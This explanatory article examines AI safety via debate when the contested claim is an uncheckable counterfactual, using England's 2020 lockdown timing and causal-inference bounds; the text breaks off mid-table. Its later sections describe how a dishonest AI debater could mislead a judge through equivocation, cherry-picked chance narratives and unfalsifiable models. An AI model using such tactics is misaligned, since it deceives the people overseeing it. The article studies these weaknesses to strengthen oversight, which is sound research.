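# Judge priors in AI debates about counterfactuals that no observation can settle

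## AI debate, its judge, and claims about what would have happened

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. The hope is that truth is easier to defend than falsehood, so a judge can reward the right answer, even one it could not have worked out alone. Claims about what would have happened had someone acted differently are difficult for the method because the judge may have nothing to check them against.

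### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, started from a limit on human feedback. People can train a system by rating its answers only if they can tell good answers from bad ones, and an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A second system could point the flaw out. But the alleged flaw may itself rest on a mistake that the human can't see, and so on down. Their proposal turns this regress into a game:

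1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states its answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The judge's instructions could be as simple as "pick the agent who said the most useful true thing". Nobody assigns the agents sides, so both may give the same answer and neither has to lie. After training, developers can stop at step 2 and take the answer.

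The case for debate depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, Irving and colleagues expect both agents to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither agent gains by changing only its own. They treat the claim as an empirical matter that could hold in some settings and fail in others.

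### How a dispute shrinks

The first example in "AI Safety via Debate" is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The broad question has narrowed to one about passport processing, which the judge can look up. The debate has followed a single path through a large tree of possible arguments, without listing every advantage of every destination. If both agents are strong, the result is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two Go professionals is evidence about which of them is better.

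Counting primes is a more exact example of this narrowing. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and the judge can't count them. Bob thinks the total is wrong and asks her to split it into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. The judge only has to check that the two counts add up to the total. If they do and the total is false, at least one of the counts must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that count in the same way. Each round halves the disputed range until a single number is left, and the judge tests whether that number is prime.

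Irving and colleagues generalise this by replacing the human judge with a simple algorithm, H, which returns 1 for "true" and 0 for "false" and runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length). Write q for the question and x₀, x₁ and so on for the successive statements. Alice can win with best play if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Alice can win if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, with the judge H siding with her at the end. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debates of this form can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Perfect play in turn-limited Go is one of them. The authors offer this result only as an analogy for debates with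 human judges. For counterfactuals, it matters most that the theorem lets one choose an H whose verdict at the end of the debate is correct. Debate can help a judge who gets the last small question right to settle harder questions, but it can't make the judge get that last question right.

Irving and colleagues' experiment had the same structure. The judge, a classifier, had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the judge chose between two labels in the debate instead of ten, although the liar got credit if any of the nine wrong labels would have worked. The agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't falsify their values. The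 researchers say that debate depends on this constraint, and that arguing over the result of a coin flip is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

Later work has kept this requirement under the name "good human input". The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has sketched a safety case for debate (a structured argument that a system trained this way would be safe enough to use). The sketch compares debate with an ideal procedure that would generate every argument and counterargument and call on human judgement at the end of every branch. That procedure is far too demanding to run, and debate is supposed to reach the same answers using a fraction of the resources. Those answers will be true only if the human judgements are good, which is one of the sketch's main assumptions. Random errors should average out over training, but systematic ones won't,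 and the team expects this to be among the hardest parts of the case to defend.

Irving and colleagues had already raised a version of this worry. They asked whether Bob can change the judge's mind when Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Psychologists call the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion "belief bias". Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies, including majority votes among judges, better instructions, and finding out which questions people cannot judge with confidence. They also recommend that judges reward an agent who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified.

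### Three kinds of claim that a judge cannot check

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had something been different. To assess one, a person needs a causal model, which describes what affects what and so lets them derive what an action would change. A judge's prior is the set of probabilities they give to rival claims or causal models before hearing the debate. Even a judge who reasons flawlessly needs a prior, so having one is not the same as having belief bias.

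Counterfactuals are not the only claims that a judge can't check during a debate, and the others are less troublesome.

Some claims are forecasts, such as "England will have another national lockdown before 2040." Nobody knows yet whether this is true, but we will know by 2040 at the latest. A trainer could delay the reward until then, or at least use old forecasts to measure how often a judge gets them right.

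Other claims concern definite facts that the judge lacks the time or skill to check, such as the number of primes below a huge number or the location of the first error in a proof thousands of pages long. Debate was designed to get around this limitation.

Waiting won't settle a counterfactual about a single historical episode, because the date has passed and events went the other way. Spending more won't settle it either if no archive or instrument holds a record of what would have happened. A claim is unresolvable when no observation available now or later would settle it, and many counterfactuals about policy seem to be unresolvable. Other counterfactuals can be tested. An engineer who wonders what a program would have output with a different setting can change the setting and run it again.

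Forecasts can also turn into counterfactuals. Suppose an adviser forecasts on 15 March 2020 that if England locks down tomorrow, deaths by July will stay below 34,000. If the government then waits another week, the condition is not met and the forecast can never be tested. Debates about which action to take are full of such claims, since at most one of the rival actions goes ahead. The vacation question looked tractable because the debaters happened to disagree about getting a passport, but it has the same form, since a traveller who goes to Alaska never learns what Bali would have been like.

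### England's first lockdown

One possible test case is whether a lockdown one week earlier would have cut England's first-wave COVID-19 deaths by at least 30%.

The UK government introduced advisory restrictions, including household quarantine and social distancing, on 16 March 2020, and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. In its Module 2 report on political decision-making, announced in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week sooner. It estimated that the delay led to about 23,000 deaths in England up to 1 July 2020, or 48% of the first-wave toll. It also found that if the government had brought in restrictions earlier still, the mandatory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

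The figure comes from an Imperial College London model. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) simulated how the virus spread in care homes and the wider community, and how patients moved through hospital, in each of England's seven health service regions. The researchers fitted the simulation to records of deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy, swab tests and antibody surveys, then ran it again with the lockdown date moved. Locking down a week earlier reduced estimated first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds 95% of the probability, given the model and the data) of 15,900 to 38,400. A 30% cut would have left about 34,000 deaths, which is inside that interval, so even someone who trusts the model completely should answer "probably" and not "certainly".

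The Inquiry's executive summary said that modelling "has established" the reduction, but its chair, Baroness Hallett, wrote in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* only that the evidence "suggests" it. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that "established" overstated the certainty of the result. It had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, the Imperial professor who gave the Inquiry the figure, that the simulation brought forward both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown itself. Readers of the summary would have thought that only the lockdown moved. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the word was too definitive, but replied that the Imperial paper had not made the role of the voluntary measures clear. The Inquiry stood by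 its conclusion, which it said rested on the whole of the evidence. "A lockdown one week earlier" could therefore describe at least two different histories, and two debaters would first have to agree on which one they were debating.

Other modellers have reached different answers. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* also simulated introducing both the voluntary and the mandatory measures a week earlier, and found about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, criticised the Imperial model itself. That model let the trend in transmission bend at only 12 chosen dates, most of them dates of government announcements or interventions. Wood and Wit rebuilt it with a smooth curve that could bend at any time to fit the data, corrected two assumptions about how fast the illness progresses, and left out one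 stream of test results that they considered unreliable. In their version, infections were probably already falling some days before the lockdown began. They did not claim that lockdowns had no effect, but concluded that the Imperial model gave no sound basis for saying how many people would have died under a different timetable.

That dispute is partly about what actually happened, since the date infections peaked is a fact about March 2020, even if it is hard to recover. A cleaner pair of models helps isolate the part that no such fact would settle.

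### Two illustrative models of the same record

The two causal models below are illustrative. Their numbers are invented, they replace the real sequence of measures with a single order, and they treat deaths as becoming visible all at once on 23 March, although deaths rose gradually after the first on 5 March.

In the order model, people cut their contacts when the government orders them to. If the order comes a week earlier, contacts fall a week earlier, and first-wave deaths are 50% lower.

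In the visible-deaths model, people obey only once they can see that others are dying. If the order comes on 16 March, most people still don't obey it until 23 March. The early order has a small effect, for example by closing venues, and deaths drop by 10%.

| | Order model | Visible-deaths model |
|---|---|---|
| Order on 23 March, deaths already visible (what happened) | Contacts fall from 23 March | Contacts fall from 23 March |
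| Order on 16 March, deaths not yet visible (never happened) | Contacts fall from 16 March; 50% fewer deaths | Most contacts fall only from 23 March; 10% fewer deaths |
| Would deaths have fallen by at least 30%? | Yes | No |

Both models fit the record equally well because the order and the visible deaths appeared at the same time. Only days with an order in force and no visible deaths could distinguish them, and there were none in this simplified England. Models that assign the same probability to the available record but imply different answers to a counterfactual are observationally equivalent. More data of the same kind, such as finer daily counts of deaths or contacts, would not favor either model.

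Suppose one AI debater defends the order model and another defends the visible-deaths model. On one view, debate can only expose inconsistencies. A debater may catch the other misreporting a death count or relying on two assumptions that can't both hold, but once each side has repaired its account, both are coherent and no observation can settle which is right. The judge then has to rely on their own causal model, so the verdict reflects the prior they started with. The main reply is that judges seldom start out knowing all the relevant evidence, or with a causal model they would refuse to revise. Debaters can bring out evidence that both sides accept and look for cruxes, which are subsidiary claims whose resolution would change a party's view on the main question. One crux might be how people behaved in places where an order came before any visible deaths. If some cruxes can be checked,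 judges who started far apart may end up closer together, even though the counterfactual itself stays unresolved.

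## Why no observation can settle a counterfactual

England had only one epidemic that spring and one first lockdown, and more cases would help a great deal in judging the order model and the visible-deaths model. But even a perfect experiment on thousands of people leaves some counterfactuals unsettled, and in a medical trial one can calculate exactly how much uncertainty remains.

### Two outcomes, one of them always missing

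Suppose a doctor treats a patient and the patient recovers. Whether the treatment deserves the credit depends on what would have happened without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave this question a precise form, using a model that he credited to the statistician Donald Rubin. Call the patient u, the treatment t and the absence of treatment c. The patient has two potential outcomes: Y_t(u), the result if u gets the treatment, and Y_c(u), the result if u goes without. The effect of the treatment on u is the difference between them:

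Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

If recovery counts as 1 and failure to recover as 0, the effect of treatment is 1 for a patient who recovers only if treated, −1 for one who recovers only if untreated, and 0 for everyone else.

A treatment's effect on a patient is the difference between the patient's outcome with it and without it, and the doctor can observe only one of those outcomes. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. One of his examples is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We can see her test score at the end, but not the score she would have got if she had spent that year on the standard programme.

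People still draw causal conclusions, usually by substituting another observation for the missing one. Someone who wants to know whether a switch controls a light flicks it on and off. That works if the room behaves the same way from one minute to the next (Holland's "temporal stability") and if the earlier flick doesn't affect the later result ("causal transience"). If the light had been flickering all evening, flicking the switch once would prove little. A chemist might instead compare two samples, assuming that they would respond identically ("unit homogeneity"). Careful preparation can make these assumptions believable, but nobody can verify them, because that would require the missing observation.

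The other solution is to ask about the average effect over a large population instead of the effect on u. If a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, the treated patients are a random sample of everyone, so their recovery rate estimates what the rate would be if everyone were treated. The untreated patients' recovery rate likewise estimates what it would be if nobody were treated, and the difference between the two rates estimates the average effect. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value, and a randomised trial identifies the average effect. It provides much less information about the effect on a particular patient. Holland warns that if effects vary a lot, the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it".

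### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Answers at one level generally don't determine the answers at the levels above it.

- Association concerns what goes with what. Do people who take this drug die less often than people who don't?
- Intervention concerns what happens if we act. How many people would die if we gave the drug to everyone?
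- A counterfactual concerns a known case with something changed. This man took the drug and died. Would he have lived without it?

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, describe a hypothetical drug that looks protective when people choose whether to take it but is slightly harmful. Among people who chose for themselves, 2 in every 1,000 users died, compared with 28 in every 1,000 non-users. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. The results differ because terminally ill patients avoid the drug when given the choice. Suppose someone sues the manufacturer over the death of Mr A, who took the drug. Neither comparison directly answers the court's question, because it concerns a man who both chose the drug and died.

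Pearl's framework does give that question a definite meaning. His causal models are sets of equations, one for each variable. To find out what would have happened to Mr A without the drug, we keep everything that the actual events reveal about him, replace the equation that determines whether he takes the drug with the fixed value "no", and solve the rest. The answer depends on the equations, and different equations can fit the same data.

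The lockdown question also belongs at the counterfactual level, because we know how the spring of 2020 went and are asking how that same spring would have gone if one date had been different.

### What a trial leaves open

Take a trial in which 70% of treated patients recover and 40% of untreated patients do, and suppose it is so large that sampling error doesn't matter. Every patient falls into one of four groups. Write h for the share who are helped (they recover only if treated), e for the share who recover either way, m for the share who are harmed (they recover only if untreated) and n for the share who recover neither way. The trial supplies two equations, and a third holds because the shares add up to everyone:

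h + e = 0.70

e + m = 0.40

h + e + m + n = 1.

With four unknowns and three equations, one share is free to vary. In terms of e, the others are h = 0.70 − e, m = 0.40 − e and n = e − 0.10. Since m and n can't be negative, e must be between 0.10 and 0.40. The share of patients who recover only if treated, h, can therefore be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

| Per 100 patients | Nobody harmed | As many harmed as possible |
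|---|---|---|
| Recover only if treated | 30 | 60 |
| Recover either way | 40 | 10 |
| Recover only if untreated | 0 | 30 |
| Recover neither way | 30 | 0 |
| Total who recover if all get the treatment | 70 | 70 |
| Total who recover if none get it | 40 | 40 |

Suppose a trial finds good outcomes in 70% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients. The treatment might help 30 people in 100 and harm nobody, or it might help 60 and harm 30. Both possibilities produce the same trial results, so enrolling another million patients would measure the two rates more precisely but wouldn't show which possibility is true.

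A treated patient in the trial who recovered belongs either to the group the treatment helps or to the group that recovers either way, and together these make up 70 patients in 100. The chance that she recovered because of the treatment is therefore h/0.70, which ranges from 0.30/0.70 (43%) to 0.60/0.70 (86%). So the trial doesn't even settle whether the treatment is more likely than not the reason she recovered.

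Tian and Pearl call this chance the probability of necessity, and they derived the limits for any pair of recovery rates. If p₁ is the rate with treatment and p₀ the rate without, then

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ h ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀),

and dividing throughout by p₁ gives the limits on the probability of necessity. They also showed that the limits are sharp, meaning that nobody can tighten them without more data or a further assumption. The range from 43% to 86% holds only if the treated patients are as good as a random sample, as they are inside the trial. For someone who chose the treatment at home, the trial alone sets no limit at all, because the people who choose it might all be people it helps, or none of them might be.

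A range is sometimes enough to settle whether something is "more likely than not". The lower limit is 1 − p₀/p₁ whenever treatment raises the recovery rate, so it passes one half once treated patients recover more than twice as often as untreated ones. If only 30% of the untreated patients had recovered, the range would have started at 57%, which would have settled the question. Courts have often used the same threshold for harmful exposures, holding a defendant responsible only if exposure more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl point out that this rule is cautious. If nothing else distorts the comparison, more than doubling the risk guarantees a probability above one half, but the probability can also be above one half when the increase is smaller.

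### Assumptions that produce a single answer

The usual way to get a single number instead of a range is to assume that the treatment harms nobody, a condition Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. Then m is zero, so e must be 0.40 and h 0.30. That gives a 43% probability that the recovered patient owes her recovery to the treatment, so she would probably have recovered anyway.

Other assumptions give different probabilities. If every patient would recover under at least one of the two conditions, then n is zero, h is 0.60 and the probability is 86%. If the two potential outcomes are statistically independent, so that whether someone recovers with treatment has no bearing on whether they would recover without it, the probability is 60%. All of these assumptions fit the trial perfectly, but whether "more likely than not" is true depends on which one we choose.

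The trial can't confirm that the treatment harms nobody, since its results are just as compatible with harm to 30 patients in 100. Tian and Pearl found a partial test that uses records from people who chose for themselves whether to take the treatment. If the treatment never prevents a recovery, the overall recovery rate in those records must lie between the 40% expected if nobody were treated and the 70% expected if everybody were. A rate of 75% would mean either that some people recovered without the treatment who would not have recovered with it, or that the trial enrolled a different sort of patient. A rate of 60% would pass the test but wouldn't prove that the treatment is harmless, because that rate is also compatible with plenty of harm. A doctor who believes the treatment harms nobody usually relies on knowledge of how it works in the body.

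### Data that narrow the range

Data can help at the counterfactual level. Mr A's case has an answer, although the trial alone doesn't supply it. Suppose half of 2,000 people chose the drug. The trial implies that if nobody took it, 14 in 1,000 would die, or 28 of the 2,000. The 28 non-users who died account for all of these deaths, so none of the users would have died without the drug, and the drug killed the two users who did die. The probability of necessity is therefore 100%. Someone who looked only at the trial might have put it at 12.5%, reasoning that 2 of every 16 deaths among people given the drug were extra. Tian and Pearl chose their numbers so that the range would narrow to a single value, and they still had to assume that the trial's patients resembled everyone else.

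Researchers can also split the patients by something they measured beforehand. *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (Cai, 2012) calculates limits within each subgroup and then combines them, which can narrow the range without any new assumption. Continuing the example with invented figures, suppose a blood test divides the patients into two equal halves. In the first half, 100% recover with treatment and 20% without. In the second, 40% recover with treatment and 60% without. The overall rates are still 70% and 40%. The treatment must help exactly 80% of the first half and between 0% and 40% of the second, so overall it helps between 40% and 60%. For a treated patient who recovered, if we don't know which half she belongs to, the probability of necessity now lies between 57% and 86%, so the treatment was more likely than not necessary for her recovery. The lower recovery rate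 with treatment in the second half also shows that the treatment harms some people.

*Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves sharp bounds on these probabilities for treatments and outcomes with any finite number of values. No one can narrow the bounds from a given set of trial results and observational records without adding an assumption or collecting a different kind of data.

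### One policy, one country

A government that applies a policy once to a whole country has less information than the patients' doctor, who knows both recovery rates. It learns one outcome under one condition, as if the trial had only a treated group. If we know that 70% recovered with treatment but nothing about what happens without it, we can't say whether the treatment did anything, and the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

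Randomisation can't fill the gap, because there is no population to average over. Holland notes that the statistical solution supposes a large population and not "one or two units". The stand-ins remain, but they are much less reliable for countries than for light switches. One could compare England with a country that locked down earlier, but this assumes that the two would have responded alike, despite differences in age, household size, travel and how far the virus had already spread. One could also compare England with itself when it locked down again in November 2020. But causal transience fails badly in that comparison, because by then some people had immunity, hospitals had learned to treat the disease better, and everybody had already lived through one lockdown.

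Tian and Pearl raise a related concern about using their limits to guide policy. The calculations assume that whatever makes a person respond to a treatment stays the same between the observation and the decision. They consider this assumption reasonable for a patient's genes but less so for an economy, where people constantly react to outside shocks and to one another. An epidemic seems more like an economy in this respect.

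Even assigning lockdown dates at random, which is impossible, would not fully solve the problem. Suppose 200 countries had drawn their dates by lot, and deaths had stayed below some threshold in 70% of the early group and 40% of the late group. We would know the average effect of locking down early, provided that infections crossing borders didn't distort the comparison. But for a country that locked down late and exceeded the threshold, we could give only a range for the probability that an earlier lockdown would have kept deaths below it. Modellers such as Knock and colleagues can offer a single estimate for England because they use equations to fill in what the record doesn't show.

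### Whether there is a fact to find

An outcome that nobody can observe may still be a fact. *A Theory of Conditionals* (Stalnaker, 1968) describes why counterfactuals bother empiricists. Many look like factual claims that could have been false, and such claims ought to be open to empirical evidence, but these concern possibilities that never came about. *Most Counterfactuals are False*, by Hájek, quotes a pair of stories Stalnaker later told about this. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, and someone runs off with it before they see how it landed. One is sure it was heads, the other tails. Neither has a reason, but one of them is right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and the two argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker thought that in this case we feel little inclination to say that one of them must be right.

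Some of these disputes come from loose wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) repeats a question from the philosopher W. V. Quine: if Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? Either answer can be right, depending on whether the conversation is about his brutality or his weapons. Debaters can remove the ambiguity by agreeing which facts to carry over into the imagined case. The untossed coin is harder because more careful wording doesn't help.

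Stalnaker and David Lewis gave the two standard accounts, both based on possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On both accounts, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the worlds where A happens and which otherwise differ as little as possible from ours. They disagree about cases where several worlds are equally close to ours. In *Counterfactuals and Comparative Possibility* (1973), Lewis supposes that the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots. A world where both are French may be exactly as close to ours as one where both are Italian. Lewis requires C to hold in all the closest worlds, so on his account it is false that both would have been French and false that both would have been Italian, although they might have been either.

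Stalnaker's theory allows only one closest world, so it is always true that either C would have happened or C would not have happened, a principle called conditional excluded middle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* explains, he treats the composers as a case of vagueness, because nothing in our use of language determines which world counts as closest. However we settle it, one of the two claims is true, but neither is true on every way of settling it, so neither is determinately true. His theory differs from Lewis's less than it first appears. Lewis (1981), in *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals*, observed that a counterfactual is true on his own theory exactly when it is true on Stalnaker's however one breaks the ties, so one that is false for Lewis may be indeterminate for Stalnaker.

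Stalnaker and Lewis both have decent arguments on their side. When asked how likely it is that a fair coin, never flipped, would have landed heads, most people answer 50%. This favours Stalnaker, because the answer makes sense if exactly one of "heads" and "tails" is true, but little sense if both are certainly false. Ordinary language also favours him, since "it's not true that you'd live if you ate that mushroom" sounds equivalent to "you'd die if you ate it". Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, report that evidence of this kind has recently won conditional excluded middle more supporters. Lewis's theory, however, explains why the natural way to deny that something would have happened is to say that it might not have. Stalnaker has to read "might" as an expression of our own uncertainty about the whole conditional.

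The potential outcomes notation is closer to Stalnaker's view. When Holland writes Y_c(u), he assumes that each treated patient would have had one definite result without treatment. If recovery is partly a matter of chance, there may be no such result, and the four groups in the trial would then be useful but not real.

Hájek accepts that consequence of chance and goes much further. He holds that "if the coin were tossed, it would land heads" is plainly false as long as tails is possible, however heavily the coin is biased. He argues against the rule that a high enough chance makes a "would" claim true. Suppose a coin has a 0.999999 chance of heads. By that rule, if it were tossed 100 million times, toss 1 would land heads, toss 2 would land heads, and so on, so it would land heads every time. But the chance of at least one tails is almost 1, so the same rule implies that it would not land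 heads every time, which is a contradiction. Raising the bar for a "high" chance doesn't help, because more tosses bring the contradiction back. Hájek keeps the step of combining the claims and rejects the rule that a high chance is enough.

Quantum mechanics appears to make almost everything slightly chancy, so Hájek concludes that most counterfactuals people utter are false, including "if I were to jump, I would come down". He adds that most are still fine to assert. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, he also argues that Lewis and Stalnaker's shared appeal to the "most similar" worlds has structural problems of its own. His conclusion that most counterfactuals are false is hard to accept, but the coin argument does show a difference between what would very likely have happened and what would have happened.

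England's case probably combines Stalnaker's two stories. Whether most people would have obeyed an order on 16 March plausibly depended on attitudes they already held that week, so there may be a fact about it, like the result of the stolen coin. Exactly who would then have caught the virus may have depended on chance encounters that never happened.

### What an honest debater could assert

Suppose that deaths fall by 50% in some of the closest histories in which England locks down a week earlier, and by 10% in the rest. On Lewis's view, a debater who says deaths would have fallen by at least 30% is wrong, and so is an opponent who says they would have fallen by less. An honest debater could say that deaths might have fallen by at least 30% and would have fallen by at least 10%. The wording of the question therefore matters. If "no" means "it is not the case that deaths would have fallen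 by at least 30%", it is the correct answer. If it means "deaths would have fallen by less than 30%", both answers are false and the judge has no correct one to pick.

On Stalnaker's view, the same two debaters can truthfully agree that one of their claims holds, but neither can truthfully present their own as settled. They can say how likely each claim is, as people do with the unflipped coin.

On Hájek's view, an honest debater can make almost no plain "would" claims. Even if every remotely plausible history in which England locked down a week earlier had half the deaths, some freak chain of infections could have produced more. A judge told to reward "the most useful true thing" would have to reject most ordinary causal claims or accept claims that are false but reasonable to assert. The debater's safest course is to include the chance in the claim, for example by saying that if England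 had locked down a week earlier, there would have been a high chance of at least 30% fewer deaths.

Lewis and Stalnaker could both accept that wording too, so it is probably the best one for a debate. But it is still a counterfactual, and the order model and the visible-deaths model imply different answers to it.

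## What debaters can still expose when nothing can be checked

In the simplified England described earlier, the order and the visible deaths arrived together on 23 March. Alice and Bob debate whether an order one week earlier would have cut first-wave deaths by at least 30%. Alice says yes and defends the order model, while Bob says no and defends the visible-deaths model.

### A debate that ends in the wrong kind of claim

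Alice argues that people cut their contacts on 23 March because the government told them to that day, so an order on the 16th would have cut contacts a week earlier and prevented half the deaths. Bob accepts the date but says people stayed at home because that was also the day they first saw others dying. He says an order on the 16th would have closed the pubs and done little else. Alice replies that people would have followed the order just as well a week earlier, while Bob thinks most of them would have ignored it.

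Alice and Bob accept the same daily counts of contacts and deaths, and they agree that deaths would have halved if contacts had fallen on 16 March. They disagree only about whether most people would have cut their contacts before 23 March if the government had given the order on 16 March. This question is as narrow as the one about passport processing, but the judge can't look up the answer, because every day in the record has either both the order and visible deaths or neither. Bob could ask Alice about Londoners and everyone else separately, much as he made her split the count of primes. That wouldn't help, because each half would still be a claim about what people would have done, whereas the prime debate ends at a number the judge can test.

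By contrast, *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates between people at OpenAI about a question that observation can settle. An ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in a glass of water. When it melts, does the water level fall, rise or stay the same? Debaters can argue for a long time about whether the bubble matters, but the judge can mark the water level on the glass and wait for the ice to melt. (The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.) Even if the debate is about a cube that somebody threw away yesterday, the judge can test another one, because ice cubes are much more alike than epidemics are.

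Irving and colleagues built a similar ending into a game for human players. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge doesn't, and each debater may reveal one pixel. Alice says a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to lie, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and they continue until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which Alice reveals. The honest debater usually won in informal play.

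Without the pixel, the game would be like debating a coin flip that nobody reveals. For any argument that the coin landed heads, there is an equally good one for tails, so the verdict carries no information about the coin.

### What an opponent can still catch

Bob isn't helpless just because the last claim is uncheckable. He can still catch Alice in several kinds of error, and she can catch him in the same ones:

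- **A false statement about the record.** If Alice says that contacts fell on 20 March, before anyone had seen deaths, Bob can produce the counts that put the fall on 23 March.
- **A causal model that fails on known data.** Suppose Alice had defended a model in which people take two weeks to act on an order. That model puts the fall in contacts on 6 April, so the record refutes it.
- **A broken commitment.** Alice may rely on one meaning of "lockdown" early in the debate and another later on.
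- **Incoherent probabilities.** Alice may give a 70% chance that deaths would have fallen by at least 30%, but only a 50% chance that they would have fallen by at least 20%.

A debater can also mislead without making any of these errors. Alice might narrate the missing spring day by day, with an infected traveller who happens to stay at home and a party that happens to fall through. Chance plays a part at every step, and she can pick the lucky outcome each time. Irving and colleagues warned that in a simulation with random noise, every step of such a story could look plausible even if its ending was extremely improbable, and they left the problem open. Bob might find some overall measure that changes in a way chance wouldn't explain, but they doubted that such a measure always exists. He could also tell an equally plausible story with a different ending. That would be some evidence that individual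 stories can't settle the question, but a dishonest Bob could do the same to a fair story.

### Cross-examination

Bob can only catch Alice breaking a commitment if she has made one. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the honest agent won less often when the liar did not have to commit. With six pixels, the honest agent won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name a false digit before play began, and 74.4% when the liar could win with any wrong digit. With four pixels, removing the commitment lowered the rate from 85.2% to 59.7%.

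Debaters can shift the meaning of words much more easily than the meaning of digits. In the real dispute about England, "a lockdown one week earlier" may or may not include the voluntary measures. If Bob says that the lockdown alone would have made little difference, Alice can say she meant the voluntary measures too. If he then objects that the question was only about the lockdown, she can switch to that narrower meaning.

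In their physics debates, Barnes and colleagues repeatedly saw the dishonest debater make a claim with two readings, one true but useless and the other useful but false, and switch to whichever was safer. The honest debater had 250 characters to explain the switch to a judge who was new to the subject. Their remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater picks something the opponent wrote earlier and questions a copy of the opponent, restored to the moment of writing. The copy hasn't seen the later debate, so it can't adapt its answer to what the opponent now needs. The debater can ask the question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer they like. AI debaters are easy to copy. For human debaters, the researchers suggested substitutes, such as replaying the debate from the earlier round.

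In another of their examples about primes, a dishonest debater claims that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, the claim is true, but 5 has already been counted among the smaller primes. If it doesn't, 7 is the only one. Once a copy has said whether the range includes 5, the honest debater knows which part of the argument to attack.

In the lockdown debate, Bob would ask copies of Alice whether her earlier lockdown includes the voluntary measures, so that she has to commit to one answer or contradict herself. If they say no, he can object when she cites the Imperial estimate, because that simulation moved those measures too. If they say yes, he can argue that she has changed the question. If they disagree, he can show the judge both answers.

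In theory, with idealised debaters, cross-examination greatly extends what debate can settle, from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The researchers also found it promising in several practical examples, although they worried that a sufficiently evasive debater might escape it. They were more concerned about arguments too long or confusing for either side to fault. One researcher, playing both debaters on a question about water squirting from two pipes, was fairly sure that an argument was wrong because its conclusion would allow a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't find the flaw. A debater who brings in a large epidemic simulation could give an opponent the same trouble.

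The questions were also chosen to have one clearly right answer, but several caused problems because the supposedly dishonest case turned out to be reasonable. The lockdown question would probably have had the same problem. Cross-examination can force Alice to hold one position throughout, but if she has worked out the order model properly, she will answer every question consistently even if the model is false.

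### Probabilities that contradict each other

Irving and colleagues suggested that when an argument combines many pieces of weak evidence, debaters should state their confidence in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. The opponent can also check whether the stated probabilities are consistent with each other.

Alice's probabilities are inconsistent. She gives a 70% chance that deaths fall by at least 30%, but only a 50% chance that they fall by at least 20%. Any fall of at least 30% is also a fall of at least 20%, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. Her figures imply a probability of 50% − 70% = −20% that deaths fall by at least 20% but less than 30%.

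Bob can turn this into a set of bets that makes money whatever the truth is, which philosophers call a Dutch book. If Alice thinks something has a 70% chance, she should consider 70p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it is true. Bob sells her a ticket on "at least 30%" for 70p and buys one from her on "at least 20%" for 50p, so he starts 20p ahead.

| How far deaths would have fallen | Bob pays Alice | Alice pays Bob | Bob's total gain |
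|---|---|---|---|
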